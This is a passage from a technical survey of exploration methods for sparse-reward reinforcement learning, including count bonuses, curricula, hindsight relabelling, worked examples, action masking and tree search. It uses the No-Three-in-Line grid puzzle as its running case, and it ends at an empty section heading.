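The count bonus favours play. Take 100 steps with an alarm that never rings. After inspection, the agent sees the same observation almost every time, and its bonuses add up to about 19:

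$$1+\frac1{\sqrt2}+\frac1{\sqrt3}+\dots+\frac1{\sqrt{100}}\approx 18.6,$$

plus a little more if the first observation was different. In play mode, it can spread its observations over three symbols, seeing one about 50 times and two others about 25 times each, for a total of about 30. Viteri and colleagues prove that for any horizon of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises the expected bonus skips inspection. A reward for surprising observations leads to the same choice at every discount factor between 0 and 1.

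Their result concerns the best policy for an intrinsic reward alone, so it doesn't predict what PPO would learn from a bonus combined with a task reward, which could make inspection worthwhile. Some intrinsic rewards also avoid the problem. Suppose an agent has a finite list of possible worlds and gives each a probability. A reward equal to the total information the agent gains about which world is real always ranks a strictly more informative policy higher. But the agent must keep track of those probabilities to compute the reward.

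### Bonuses with a sense of direction

A bonus can use a designer's knowledge without giving up on novelty. Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, start from a rough estimate $\tilde V(s)$ of the best achievable return from each state. They assume that it is accurate to within a known factor B:

$$\tilde V(s)\le V^*(s)\le B\,\tilde V(s).$$

Their algorithm makes two changes to a standard method that plans with a table of visit counts. It scales the bonus to roughly $\tilde V/\sqrt N$, so the agent is less drawn to unfamiliar states that look unpromising. It also caps its own value estimates at $B\tilde V$. If an action's capped value is below what the agent could get elsewhere, the algorithm soon stops trying that action and never has to explore the states reachable only through it.

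In a corridor with the agent in the middle and the goal at the left end, a plain count bonus sends the agent both ways. A good estimate of the states' values rules out the right half after a few visits, which halves the number of states that matter. This cuts the main term in Gupta and colleagues' bound on lost reward by about 29%, because that term grows with the square root of the number of states that matter. In their simulations, using both changes generally worked best. The gain was much smaller in a corridor with only one way to go, because there was little to rule out. They built the estimates by randomly distorting the true values, so the tests show how much good estimates can help but not how to obtain them.

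*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) combines a count bonus with a reward that the agent learns from its own successes. The learned reward raises the value of actions that have led to a better task return than usual. A theorem compares the possible combinations on a chain of states. The agent starts at $x_0$, with a rewarded end $n_1$ states to the right and an unrewarded end $n_2$ states to the left. The last column uses $n_1=20$ and $n_2=40$.

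| Added reward | Steps needed to learn the best policy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | at least $2^{n_1-1}$ on average | 524,288 or more |
| Learned reward | at least $2^{n_1-1}$ on average | 524,288 or more |
| Count bonus | $n_1(n_1+n_2+2)$ | 1,240 |
| Both | at most $n_1+n_2+2$ | 62 or fewer |

The learned reward is useless on its own because there is no data to learn it from before the first success. The exploration bonus produces that first success, and the learned reward then leads the agent to exploit it. Without the learned reward, the agent keeps exploring after it has found the goal.

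The theorem assumes a simplified learner and a chain without randomness. Devidze also tested the combination of the bonus and the learned reward with REINFORCE and Q-learning, on a chain of the same size where 5% of moves went wrong. Over 20 runs, the combination beat either part alone and three other baselines. When the left end gave a distracting reward of 0.01, methods that learned only from task rewards could fail or end up with a poor policy.

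### Right or wrong answers

Chains and mazes have few states, and the agent visits most of them many times. Language models are closer to point placement because a model almost never writes the same long text twice. Zhang and colleagues used their coin-flip estimate to reward unusual reasoning in models that solve mathematics problems and write database queries. The task reward for the mathematics problems was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

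With GRPO, the bonus raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over six sets of mathematics problems from 40.5% to 42.2%. On the 2025 AIME, a hard school competition, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 50% to 60%, a gain of only three problems out of 30. The same model had solved 53% before any reinforcement learning.

The database results show more clearly how training narrows a model's answers. On one test set, the original model found a correct query within 16 attempts for 94.6% of questions. This fell to 82.9% after GRPO and to 85.6% with the bonus, so the bonus recovered a small part of the lost variety. It also improved accuracy on a single attempt, which rose from 69.0% before training to 74.7% with GRPO and 78.0% with the bonus.

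Zhang and colleagues had to filter the bonus heavily because it also rewarded rare characters, meaningless repetition and program code unrelated to the solution. They kept only the highest bonuses in each answer, removed isolated peaks and excluded irrelevant code. The distracting text resembles the alarm machine's display, which is new at every step but useless.

They also limited how far the bonus could change an answer's advantage:

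$$\hat A_{\text{new}}=\min\big(\hat A+\gamma\,\hat A_{\text{bonus}},\ (1\pm\alpha)\,\hat A\big),$$

with a plus sign if the original advantage is zero or positive and a minus sign if it is negative. In this formula, γ is the weight of the bonus and α, between 0 and 1, is the limit. A wrong answer can therefore never become attractive merely because it is new. But if every answer in a group is wrong, all the original advantages are zero, and the formula keeps them at zero. The bonus has no effect in precisely the situation where an all-or-nothing reward gives no signal. These results support bonuses as a way to keep successful training varied, not as a way to find a first success.

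### Nearly every arrangement of points is new

The published results don't show whether the No-Three-in-Line agent ever produced a perfect grid during training. If it never did, would a count bonus lead it to one? The table shows how thinly 455,000 random episodes would cover the partial arrangements on the 11 × 11 grid. The last column gives the average bonus for one more visit after those episodes.

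| Points on the grid | Possible arrangements | Average visits | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 121 | 3,760 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 7,260 | 63 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 287,980 | 1.6 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 8.5 million | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| 22 | 7.7 × 10²³ | practically 0 | 1 |

From the fourth point on, nearly every arrangement is new and earns a bonus close to 1, whether or not it breaks the rule. A random episode and a perfect one therefore both collect about 20 in total. The bonus acts almost like a constant, and adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the average policy gradient. Counting rotated and reflected grids as the same arrangement doesn't help, because it reduces the number of arrangements by a factor of about eight at most.

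The bonus would have some effect on the first few placements, where counts do build up. It would push the agent to try many openings, which is useful if its usual one leads to a dead end. But it would not favour the few openings that can be completed.

A trained policy also repeats itself much more than a random one. If it has settled on one near miss, the counts for that arrangement grow, and the bonus pushes it towards something else. PPO's entropy bonus has a similar purpose, but it depends only on the policy's probabilities, not on what the agent has already tried. Leaving a near miss helps only if the agent then has a reasonable chance of finding something better, but the next arrangement will usually be invalid too.

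The effect of a novelty bonus also depends on when episodes end. If they ended at the first violation, an agent that kept the rule for longer would see more new arrangements and collect a larger bonus. The bonus would then add about 1 for each valid placement, but the agent in the experiment already received that reward.

Viteri and colleagues' definition of exploration suggests a deeper reason to doubt that exploration bonuses help. It compares policies by what they reveal about which of several possible worlds is the real one. Someone who knows the rule about lines faces only one possible world and can predict the result of every placement, so all policies are equally informative and the remaining difficulty is search. The PPO agent did not know the rule at first, so it had something to discover. Once it can recognise a forbidden cell, it learns little more about the rule from new arrangements,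 though they may still help it learn which openings end badly.

### Counting conflicts instead of arrangements

A program could instead count something coarser than whole arrangements, such as how often the agent finishes with each number of collinear triples. A random set of 22 points on the 11 × 11 grid contains about 37 such triples on average. Suppose 10,000 episodes have ended with 37 triples, 100 with 15 and 4 with 8. The bonuses for these results are 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, which would draw the agent towards grids with fewer triples. When grids with 8 triples become common, grids with 7 or 6 are rarer and earn a larger bonus.

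Grids with 80 collinear triples are rare too, and the bonus would reward them just as much as rare grids with few triples. Gupta and colleagues' idea of scaling the bonus by an estimate of how promising each grid is would correct this, for example by reducing the bonus as the number of triples rises. The scaled bonus is a form of partial credit that shifts towards whatever the agent has not yet mastered. It also has the weakness of partial credit, because a grid with one collinear triple may still be many moves from a solution.

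More detailed features don't necessarily help. A program could record which of the 628 lines with at least three cells contain too many points. This describes the conflicts much better than a single number, but there are so many possible patterns that nearly every invalid grid would still count as new. Useful features would need an intermediate level of detail, such as the number of overfull lines of each slope, but nobody has shown which would work.

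Another option, used in ECO-DQN (exploratory combinatorial optimization), is to reward the agent for reaching a new *local optimum*, an arrangement that no single move improves. The 3 × 3 grid has near misses two moves away from a solution. No single move removes their last violation without creating another, so an agent that accepts only improvements gets stuck there. A bonus for each new local optimum would reward it for leaving and finding another.

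This kind of bonus doesn't reward the vast number of poor arrangements, so it is more selective than a plain count-based bonus. But the agent must be able to move or remove points, and the PPO agent could not. A large grid may also have too many local optima for a novelty bonus to single out the valid ones.

Gupta and colleagues' cap on value estimates could help in a different way, by ruling out dead ends. If only a full solution earns a reward, a program can set $\tilde V$ to 0 whenever it can prove that an arrangement is a dead end, and to 1 otherwise. For example, an arrangement is a dead end if a row still needs two points but has only one free cell. This test never rejects an arrangement that could succeed, but it misses many dead ends, including both of those in the earlier 3 × 3 example with two points on the grid.

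None of the experiments described here used a bonus on a puzzle with hard constraints like these. Malegaonkar and colleagues' invisible path is the closest, because each wrong step sends the agent back to the start, but the agent can try again within the same episode. A direct test would train the 11 × 11 agent with no bonus, with a bonus based on a count of whole arrangements, and with a bonus based on a count of collinear triples, using several seeds for each. It should record both the number of training episodes that end in a perfect grid and the final success rate, to distinguish how often the agent finds solutions from how well it learns to repeat them.

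## Curricula, relabelled goals and worked examples

Exploration bonuses change the agent's reward in the hope that it will succeed for the first time. A designer can instead keep the binary reward and make success more common by changing what the agent trains on.

### Smaller problems first

A *curriculum* orders or mixes training problems so that the agent can solve some of them from the start. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested curricula on a task that a small language model never solved. The model reads a list of connections in a star-shaped network with ten branches of ten nodes each, and must write out the path from the centre to a given end point.

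The first three methods tried were designed for rare rewards, but the success rate stayed at zero with all of them. Two score each reasoning step by how much it improves the chance of success, and the third rewards getting at least one of several attempts right. The step scores come from further attempts, so when those all fail too, no step appears to improve the chance of success.

Adding an equal number of networks with five branches of five nodes raised the model's success rate on the large networks to about 85%, with the same all-or-nothing reward. Adding easier networks did not help. When the extra networks had only two branches, the model often explored two branches of a large network and then guessed. When the branches had only two nodes, it learned to look up a single connection. A mixture of all the sizes worked, so the designer did not have to know in advance which size would help.

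Adding easier problems can also limit how much a model improves on hard ones. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on 256 mathematics problems that it almost never solved, then repeated the training with 256 easier problems mixed in, which it solved in about 30% of attempts. With the easier problems included, the model improved faster on the hard ones at first but levelled off at a lower level than when it trained on the hard problems alone. Adding problems with a 60% success rate made the result worse still.

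Qu and colleagues attribute this to *ray interference*, the tendency of training to improve whatever already earns a reward. The earlier gradient bound, pTκ, fits this explanation. If p is 0.3 on one problem and 0.0001 on another, the bound is 3,000 times larger for the easier one. The problem probably didn't arise with the star networks because they can all be solved the same way, by following a branch to its end, then going back and trying the next, whereas mathematics problems may have much less in common.

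The closest precedent for the No-Three-in-Line agent is *Generalized Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), in which Rivlin, Hazan and Karpas used PPO to train agents on five planning tasks, such as stacking blocks. The reward was 1 for meeting every goal in time and 0 otherwise. Each training episode used a problem of random size, and an untrained policy could occasionally solve the smallest ones. After 100,000 episodes with four blocks or fewer, the block-stacking agent could handle up to 100 blocks. An agent trained to carry three balls between rooms could carry 200.

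This was possible because their network accepts problems of any size. It represents a problem as a graph, with a node for each object, and applies the same weights to every node and connection, however many there are.

It failed on large versions of one task, delivering packages by truck and aeroplane. Rivlin and colleagues suspect the shared vehicles cause this, because moving a truck for one package can disrupt the delivery of another. Points on a grid interfere with each other at least as much. Each of the five tasks also has a simple strategy that works at any size, but nobody knows one for placing 2n points.

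### From the 10 × 10 grid to the 11 × 11 grid

Suppose an agent has learned to solve the 10 × 10 grid and continues training on the 11 × 11 grid. Its knowledge of the rule remains correct. If the old grid occupies one corner of the new one, all 406 of the old grid's lines with at least three cells are still lines. The extra row and column add 222 more such lines, which the agent has yet to learn.

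The network does not fit the new grid, which has 121 cells instead of 100. Cells also shift position in the input list. For example, the first cell of the second row is entry 11 on the small grid and entry 12 on the large one. Only the weights between the two hidden layers, about two thirds of the total, keep their shape.

A designer could avoid this by building the network for 121 cells from the start and blocking the extra row and column during the first stage. A graph network with a node for each cell and each line, and an edge between each cell and every line it lies on, would work on a grid of any size.

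A bigger obstacle is that a full solution on one grid can't be extended to a full solution on the next size up. A full 10 × 10 solution already has two points in every row and column, the most allowed. When the grid grows to 11 × 11, the only new cell that can take a point is the corner where the added row and column meet, so the arrangement can reach at most 21 of the 22 points needed. A full 11 × 11 solution has only 18 or 19 points in the old 10 × 10 area, because the last row and the last column each need two. An agent that keeps filling that area with 20 points, as it learned to do on the small grid, therefore can't reach a full solution on the larger one.

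A curriculum could still help. The agent would start with a good grasp of most lines, and training on several sizes together might keep it from settling on habits that suit only one size. But it would have to learn new openings, which it can't do directly on the small grid.

### Starting near the end

A curriculum can also keep the grid size fixed and shorten the task. The designer takes a known solution, removes one point and lets the agent put it back. Once the agent does this reliably, the designer removes two points, then three, and so on until the agent starts from an empty grid.

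The table gives the chance of restoring one particular 11 × 11 solution. The middle column is for an agent that picks empty cells at random. The last column is for an agent that picks only its next cell at random, because it has already learned to finish from there.

| Points missing | Random throughout | Later steps already learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 5,050 | 1 in 51 |
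| 3 | 1 in 171,700 | 1 in 34 |
| 10 | 1 in 4.3 × 10¹³ | 1 in 11 |
| 22 | 1 in 7.7 × 10²³ | 1 in 5.5 |

With 2,800 episodes per update, each new stage would begin with at least 28 successes. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) proves a similar result for a simplified language model. Training on gradually longer chains of reasoning, or with gradually shorter hints, reduces the number of samples the model needs from exponential to polynomial.

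This approach requires the designer to have a solution already. An agent trained on a single solution may memorise it, and none is available for the 75 × 75 grid. Valid partial arrangements from a greedy program are a poor substitute, because most of them may already be impossible to complete.

Language models can benefit from the same idea without a strict sequence of stages. Qu and colleagues showed a model the beginning of a human-written solution and told it to build on that. They trained it on the problems both with and without this hint, and it learned to solve about 10% more of the hard problems without the hint. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) also starts the model partway through correct solutions, and trains it only on what it writes itself.

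### Treating a miss as a hit

*Hindsight experience replay* (HER) needs no solutions. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues introduced it in *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) for agents that receive a goal as part of their input. After a failed episode, the program stores a second copy of the episode with the goal replaced by one the agent reached.

"Hindsight Experience Replay" illustrates goal relabelling with a row of n bits, each 0 or 1. The agent flips one bit at a time to match a random target and gets a reward of −1 for every step until it does. Suppose it starts at 0000 with the target 1011 and ends at 0110. Every reward in the original episode is −1, but if the target is changed to 0110, the same flips succeed. Flipping a bit that differs from the target is correct for every target, so what the network learns about 0110 also helps with 1011.

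A deep Q-network solved the task only up to 13 bits without HER, but up to 50 bits with it, where there are about 10¹⁵ possible targets. Andrychowicz and colleagues argue that exploration bonuses would not have helped, because the agent already visits varied states and there are too many to search.

They then trained a simulated robot arm to push a box, slide a puck and lift a box to a target position. Without HER the agent solved none of the three tasks. A count bonus produced some progress on sliding only, while HER led to almost perfect performance on all three. (For lifting, half of the training episodes began with the box already in the gripper, which is a small curriculum of its own.)

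Andrychowicz and colleagues also tested rewards based on the distance between the object and the target. These did much worse than the binary reward, and the agent failed all three tasks with every version, with or without HER. They suggest this may be because such rewards measure something other than success and punish clumsy early attempts, so that some agents learned not to touch the box at all. The distance-based rewards replaced the success reward instead of adding a difference in potential to it, so the experiments did not test potential-based shaping.

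HER requires an *off-policy* algorithm, which can learn from actions chosen by a different policy or for a different goal. Q-learning can do this, but a policy gradient is an average over the actions the current policy takes for the current goal. A common correction weights each episode by how much more likely its actions would have been under the new goal. If each of 22 placements were twice as likely, the weight would be 2²², or about four million, so a few episodes could dominate the update.

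*Hindsight policy gradients* (2017) adapts relabelling to policy-gradient methods. On the 8-bit task, ordinary policy gradients also found excellent policies. One relabelled version found them more than 400 batches sooner but then deteriorated, mainly because its baseline was still inaccurate. On the 16-bit task, relabelling without that baseline learned stably and efficiently.

The proportion of relabelled data also matters. Andrychowicz and colleagues got worse results with more than eight relabelled copies per original, and Vazaios et al. (2025), in *Adaptable Hindsight Experience Replay for Search-Based Learning*, found that too much relabelled data made an AlphaZero-style program unstable.

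### Why a rule is hard to relabel

A failed bit-flipping episode reaches a different target of the same kind, which can be relabelled as the goal. For a grid with three points in line, the equivalent goal would be "fill exactly these 22 cells". An agent can easily learn to fill listed cells, but this does not teach it which cells to list. The goal "no three in line" is the same in every episode, and relabelling cannot turn a grid that breaks the rule into an example of keeping it.

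One way around this is to relabel the target number of points. If the agent were given a target and could stop on reaching it, a valid arrangement stuck at 19 points would count as a success for a target of 19. The agent could then progress to larger targets, up to 22. Many of the relabelled successes would still be arrangements that can't be extended, so they could teach the agent early placements that work for 19 points but fail for 22.

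The other way is to drop the broken constraints. *Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) does this when training language models to follow instructions with several requirements. If a response meets four of five requirements, the method deletes the fifth from the instruction and stores the response as a success for the shorter instruction. It also keeps the original failure, so the model can learn which requirement made the difference.

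The table shows the share of prompts on IFBench, a test of instruction following, for which the response met every requirement.

| Model | Before training | All-or-nothing reward | Partial credit | Relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 23.8% | 25.3% | 26.6% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26.2% | 31.1% | 31.6% | 35.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 29.9% | 34.1% | 36.9% | 40.5% |

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, relabelling beat partial credit for all three models on all seven tests. Their setting suits the method, though, because instructions vary and a shorter instruction is still a realistic task. The No-Three-in-Line problem always has the same 628 lines. An agent could take a list of the lines to enforce as input and learn from grids that satisfy 627 of them, but those grids may look nothing like a full solution.

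Relabelling can work badly even when the goal is a position. Rivlin and colleagues first combined HER with a deep Q-network for their planning tasks, where a typical goal is a particular stack of blocks. They dropped HER because it "introduced a lot of bias" and performed poorly, but published no figures for this attempt. They also switched to PPO when they replaced HER with mixed problem sizes, so it is unclear which change improved performance.

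### How PatternBoost learns from its best attempts

*PatternBoost* (Charton, Ellenberg and colleagues, 2024) also learns from unsuccessful attempts, but repairs them first. The paper's example is a graph problem in which 20 points must be connected with as many edges as possible without forming a triangle, and the maximum is 100 edges.

1. A greedy program adds random edges until no more fit. In 40,000 runs it typically reached about 66 edges, and its best result, 99, occurred twice.
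2. A small transformer, the type of network used in language models, trains on the best quarter of these graphs and learns to produce similar ones.
3. The program samples new graphs from the transformer. Of 100,000 samples, 37,000 had the right format.
4. A repair step deletes edges until no triangle is left, then adds random edges for as long as the rule allows.
5. The best results become the next training set, and the loop repeats.

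The first pass through the loop produced 46 graphs with 100 edges. After five more passes, most of the distinct graphs the loop produced were optimal. Without the repair step, the best triangle-free graph after fifty rounds had only 48 edges, fewer than a typical greedy run produces.

Repairing each candidate before scoring it ensures that every result satisfies the constraint. A result can then fail only by having too few points, as PatternBoost's did with 29 on the 15 × 15 grid.

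The loop doesn't depend on full successes, since some attempts are always better than others. In effect it gives partial credit, but only valid arrangements are eligible, so breaking the rule can't improve an attempt's score. It can still get stuck on arrangements that are good but far from the best. When the task was to place as many points as possible on a 100 × 100 grid with no three forming an isosceles triangle, PatternBoost reached 160 points. The best of Charton and colleagues' other searches reached 154, and they estimate that the maximum is around 176.

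Policy gradients can use a similar selection. In *End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Architecture for Image-to-Image Reasoning Tasks*, Agarwal, Shenoy and Mausam (2021) trained networks to read pictures of mazes and Sudoku puzzles for a program that solves them. After several exploration methods failed to get training started, they kept only the highest-scoring fraction of each batch. This biases the gradient, but it got training started. It would not help when every grid in a batch scores 0.

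### Worked examples before reinforcement learning

Worked examples provide a strong training signal even when the agent would almost never find a solution itself. Suppose the right action has probability 0.001. In a one-step task with a reward of 1 for that action, the expected policy gradient for its score is 0.001 × 0.999, or about 0.001. Supervised training on an example of that action gives a gradient of 1 − 0.001 = 0.999, about a thousand times larger, because the agent doesn't have to find the action first.

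In *Physical regime changes expose formula misuse in large language models*, Ran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters, using calculations from atmospheric and environmental science in which a familiar formula stops being valid. For a doubling of carbon dioxide, for example, the linear formula gives a warming effect of 5.35 watts per square metre, while the correct logarithmic one gives 3.71.

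Before training, Qwen3-8B gave no correct answer in 1,280 attempts for 14 types of calculation. With reinforcement learning alone, it learned one of them, and a second model learned two of its five such types. Supervised training on a few worked examples, followed by the same reinforcement learning, raised accuracy by 61 percentage points. Ran and colleagues chose at random which calculations got examples, so the gain can't come from picking easy calculations.

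The claim that a model never solves a problem is stronger when it rests on more attempts. *Cog-DRIFT* (2026) counts a problem as hard if a model fails it 64 times. It rewrites these problems in an easier form and reports that what the model learns carries over to the originals. But a model with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would fail 64 times in a row more than half the time. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) requires 256 failures, which would happen to such a model only 8% of the time. Its curriculum also made some of these problems solvable for the model.

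Worked examples can also do harm. Qu and colleagues found that imitating solutions often limits what a model gains from later reinforcement learning, and *Reuse your FLOPs* warns that it can reduce exploration. Both papers concern long mathematical solutions written differently from how the model would write them. Ran and colleagues' examples mainly supplied a missing formula, which may be why imitation worked so well there.

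A solution to the No-Three-in-Line problem is a set of cells that the agent can learn to fill in any order, with no writing style to imitate. An experiment could train the agent on 100 of the 158 essentially different 11 × 11 solutions, continue with reinforcement learning, and check whether it ever produces any of the other 58. If it did, it would have learned more than the 100 solutions it was shown.

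For grids without known solutions, the examples would have to come from smaller grids or from incomplete arrangements. Ramanathan and colleagues suggest PatternBoost-style pretraining followed by PPO. The agent would start out good at identifying forbidden cells, but many of its examples would be arrangements that cannot be completed, and it would learn to imitate their early placements too.

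## Removing invalid moves: action masks and search

Worked examples can teach an agent which cells are forbidden, but the agent can still choose one by mistake. A program that can recognise forbidden moves can remove them before the agent chooses. The agent in the No-Three-in-Line experiment already had such a filter for occupied cells. Extending it to every cell that would complete a line of three would make violations impossible, even if the agent had learned nothing about the rule.

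### Inside the softmax

An action mask acts on the policy network's scores before the softmax turns them into probabilities. Let m(s, a) be 1 if action a is permitted in state s and 0 if it is forbidden, and let $l_a$ be the action's score. The masked policy is

$$\pi'_\theta(a\mid s)=\frac{m(s,a)\,e^{l_a}}{\sum_b m(s,b)\,e^{l_b}}.$$

In practice, programs replace the score of each forbidden action with a huge negative number such as −10⁸, which makes its exponential practically zero.

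In Huang and Ontañón's example, four actions have equal scores. Masking out action 2 gives the other three a probability of 1/3 each. If the agent picks action 0 and earns a reward of 1, the gradient for the four scores is (0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25) without the mask. With the mask, it is (0.67, −0.33, 0, −0.33), so the forbidden action's score doesn't change.

The policy gradient remains valid when a mask changes the probabilities. The mask either leaves each score unchanged or replaces it with a constant. Both operations are differentiable, so the masked probabilities are still differentiable functions of the network's weights. The policy-gradient formula requires nothing more, so applying it to the masked policy π′ gives the correct gradient for π′. *ZeroCode* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which uses masked PPO to design error-correcting codes, adds the condition that the mask must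 not depend on the weights. A mask computed from the points on a grid meets this condition.

The update has to use the same mask as sampling. Huang and Ontañón also tested a "naive" version that samples from the masked probabilities but computes the gradient from the unmasked ones. In the four-action example, each naive update lowers the score of the forbidden action by 0.25 times the learning rate, although the agent never chose it. The naive version collected about as much reward as proper masking, and more on the smallest map, where the agent learned to travel to a second group of resources. But its policy changed much more from one update to the next, and on the largest map it needed 49% of the training time to reach a return of 40, versus 18% for proper masking.

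Masking fails when every action is forbidden. All the scores are then −10⁸, so the softmax makes the actions equally likely and the agent picks a forbidden one. A program for the grid puzzle therefore has to end the episode when no permitted cell remains.

### Results with the mask on and off

In Huang and Ontañón's strategy game experiments, penalties for invalid commands worked well only on the smallest map, while agents with a mask reached a return of 40 on all four maps. The masked agents found their first reward within the first 0.08% of training on every map. The mask covered only two of the eight parts of a command, the choice of unit and target, so agents could still issue some invalid commands.

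Huang and Ontañón then removed the mask from trained agents. The last column of the table shows how often these agents picked an invalid unit in an episode of at most 200 steps.

| Map | Training needed to reach 40 | Return with mask | Return after removal | Invalid picks after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 9% | 40 | 33.5 | 81 |
| 10 × 10 | 11% | 40 | 25.9 | 137 |
| 16 × 16 | 11% | 40 | 17.3 | 166 |
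| 24 × 24 | 18% | 40 | 17.4 | 151 |

The agents wasted most of their steps but still gathered some resources. Removing the mask did far more damage in the survival game Craftax, where the largest network that Zabounidis and colleagues trained with a mask scored 45.6 with it and −0.9 without it.

Both results follow from the zero gradient for masked actions. Training never adjusts a forbidden action's score in the states where it is forbidden, so that score can be anything when the mask is removed. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (Lassoued, Lier and Schwung, 2026) gives this dependence on an outside mask as a reason to train the network itself to avoid some invalid actions. An agent that places points on a grid doesn't need this training, because the rule never changes and a program can always compute the mask.

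### Forbidden cells on the grid

Once two points are on the grid, every other cell on their line is forbidden. To find those cells, a program divides the difference between the two points by the greatest common divisor of its coordinates, then moves along the line using the result as its step. On the 11 × 11 grid, with coordinates from 0 to 10, the points (0, 0) and (2, 4) differ by (2, 4), so the step is (1, 2) and the forbidden cells are (1, 2), (3, 6), (4, 8) and (5, 10).

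With this mask, the final arrangement is always valid, so an episode can fail only by ending with too few points. An arrangement with 21 points still shows that at least 21 fit. The agent also no longer has to learn hundreds of lines to avoid breaking the rule, so it would matter less if the network were too small to represent them all.

The 3 × 3 grid is small enough to calculate how much the mask helps. The table gives the chance that an agent choosing moves at random reaches a full solution of six points.

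| Cells the agent chooses from | Chance of a full solution |
|---|---|
| All empty cells | 2.4% |
| Empty cells that complete no line | 29% |
| The same, minus those that leave some row or column unable to reach two points | 46% |

The mask in the second row makes success about twelve times as likely and the advantages of the first move roughly ten times as large. For a random policy, the middle cell of a side then has an advantage of +0.12, a corner −0.05 and the centre −0.29. An all-or-nothing reward would therefore give a much clearer signal from the start.

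The remaining 71% of episodes get stuck at four or five points. The third row adds a simple lookahead, which removes some of the moves that lead to dead ends, but not all. A first point in the centre still passes the test.

On larger grids, dead ends are a bigger part of the problem. At least 95% of the valid six-point arrangements on the 11 × 11 grid cannot lead to a full solution, and the basic mask permits all of them. With the reward from the original experiment, a masked agent might also settle for an incomplete arrangement. Each permitted point would earn +1 and a full solution another 100, so the agent could reliably earn 21 by placing 21 points.

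### Masked PPO on related puzzles

Ramanathan and colleagues did not mask the cells that complete a line, and no one seems to have published an experiment that trains PPO on the No-Three-in-Line problem with such a mask. The closest test uses N-Queens, a puzzle in which the player has to place N queens on an N × N chessboard so that no two share a row, column or diagonal.

Han, Dastani and Wang (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents to place one queen at a time. They gave the program the logical condition for each move, for example that no queen attacks the cell, but no way to translate the board into logical statements. A neural network learned this translation using only labels for whether each move had broken a rule. The mask then blocked every move whose condition was false according to that translation.

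The table compares plain PPO with the masked version, called NSAM. It gives the share of training episodes with at least one violation and the final reward, averaged over five runs.

| Queens | PPO: violations | PPO: reward | NSAM: violations | NSAM: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.8% | 0.0 | 2.3% | 1.0 |
| 6 | 100% | 0.0 | 1.3% | 1.0 |
| 8 | 100% | −0.1 | 1.1% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 100% | −0.6 | 1.5% | 1.0 |

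The best reward that any method achieved on these boards was 1.0. If a reward of 1.0 means that the agent placed all the queens, the agent learned more than the mask provides, because N-Queens also has dead ends. On the 4 × 4 board, an agent that chooses at random among unattacked cells places all four queens only 19% of the time.

Neither a penalty nor an unreliable mask was enough to prevent violations in the other methods compared. With ten queens, PPO with a multiplier that penalizes violations broke a rule in every episode. An earlier method used a soft mask, which makes suspect moves less likely instead of impossible. It reached a reward of 1.0 with six and eight queens but broke a rule in 98% of episodes with ten.

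This is encouraging for masked PPO on the No-Three-in-Line problem, but the comparison may exaggerate what masking adds, because the plain PPO agents were weak. They failed even with four queens, whereas Ramanathan and colleagues' agent placed 20 points correctly on a 10 × 10 grid without this kind of mask. N-Queens is also a much easier search. On a 10 × 10 board, about one in 14 million arrangements with one queen per row is a solution (724 in total), compared with one in 30 trillion arrangements of 20 points with two per row.

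*ZeroCode* has a rule that more closely resembles the one about lines. An error-correcting code adds redundant bits to a message so that a receiver can repair damage, and a matrix of zeros and ones defines the code. The agent starts with a matrix of all zeros and adds one 1 at a time. Codes tend to work worse if four 1s form the corners of a rectangle, so one of the masks blocks any cell that would complete such a rectangle. It takes three existing 1s to block a cell this way, compared with two points in the grid puzzle.

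Like the No-Three-in-Line agent, this agent used ordinary layers and took a flat list of cells as input, but its policy network was much larger, with hidden layers of 4,096 and 2,048 units. Lee and colleagues found that this design trained more stably than networks built around the graph structure of the code. At a small code size, the agent's code needed about 1 decibel less signal strength than one from an earlier reinforcement-learning method to reach the same error rate.

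Dead ends do little harm in this task. After every step, the program tests the current matrix and rewards the agent for a low error rate, so an episode that runs out of permitted cells has already produced useful codes. One run of the trained policy for the small code gave 41 valid matrices, each containing between 36 and 76 ones. The experiments don't isolate the effect of the rectangle mask, because Lee and colleagues did not train a version without it.

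They did show that a designer can tighten a mask after training. On a larger code, they limited each column to four or six 1s while running an agent that had trained without this limit, and the agent still produced good codes. For the grid puzzle, a designer could similarly train with the basic mask and add tests for dead ends later.

### Tree search over permitted cells

Zhang and colleagues did apply a full mask to the No-Three-in-Line problem, but with a search program instead of a trained policy. Their method is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, which chooses each placement after many trial runs from the current grid. Every trial has four steps:

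1. Starting from the current grid, the program follows placements it has tried before, choosing at each step the one with the highest value of the formula below.
2. When it reaches a placement it has not tried, it adds the resulting grid to its tree.
3. It fills permitted cells at random until none remain.
4. It credits the result to every placement on the path.

The formula in the first step is

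$$\bar r_a+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln M}{M_a}},$$

where $\bar r_a$ is the average reward of the trials that made placement a in the grid at that step, $M_a$ is the number of those trials and M is the number of all trials that passed through the same grid. The second term is an exploration bonus based on counts, and C sets its weight. Such a bonus was almost useless for a policy that rarely meets the same grid twice, but the search starts tens of thousands of trials from the same grid, so the counts build up. After the trials, the program makes the placement it tried most often and starts again from there.

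The reward is graded, so a trial that ends with k points earns $e^{2(k-n)/n}$, which is 7.4 for a full solution and 1 for n points. The exponential widens the gap between a good and a very good result. The program also lowers C during the search so that the bonus doesn't outweigh these small differences.

#### Keeping the list of permitted cells

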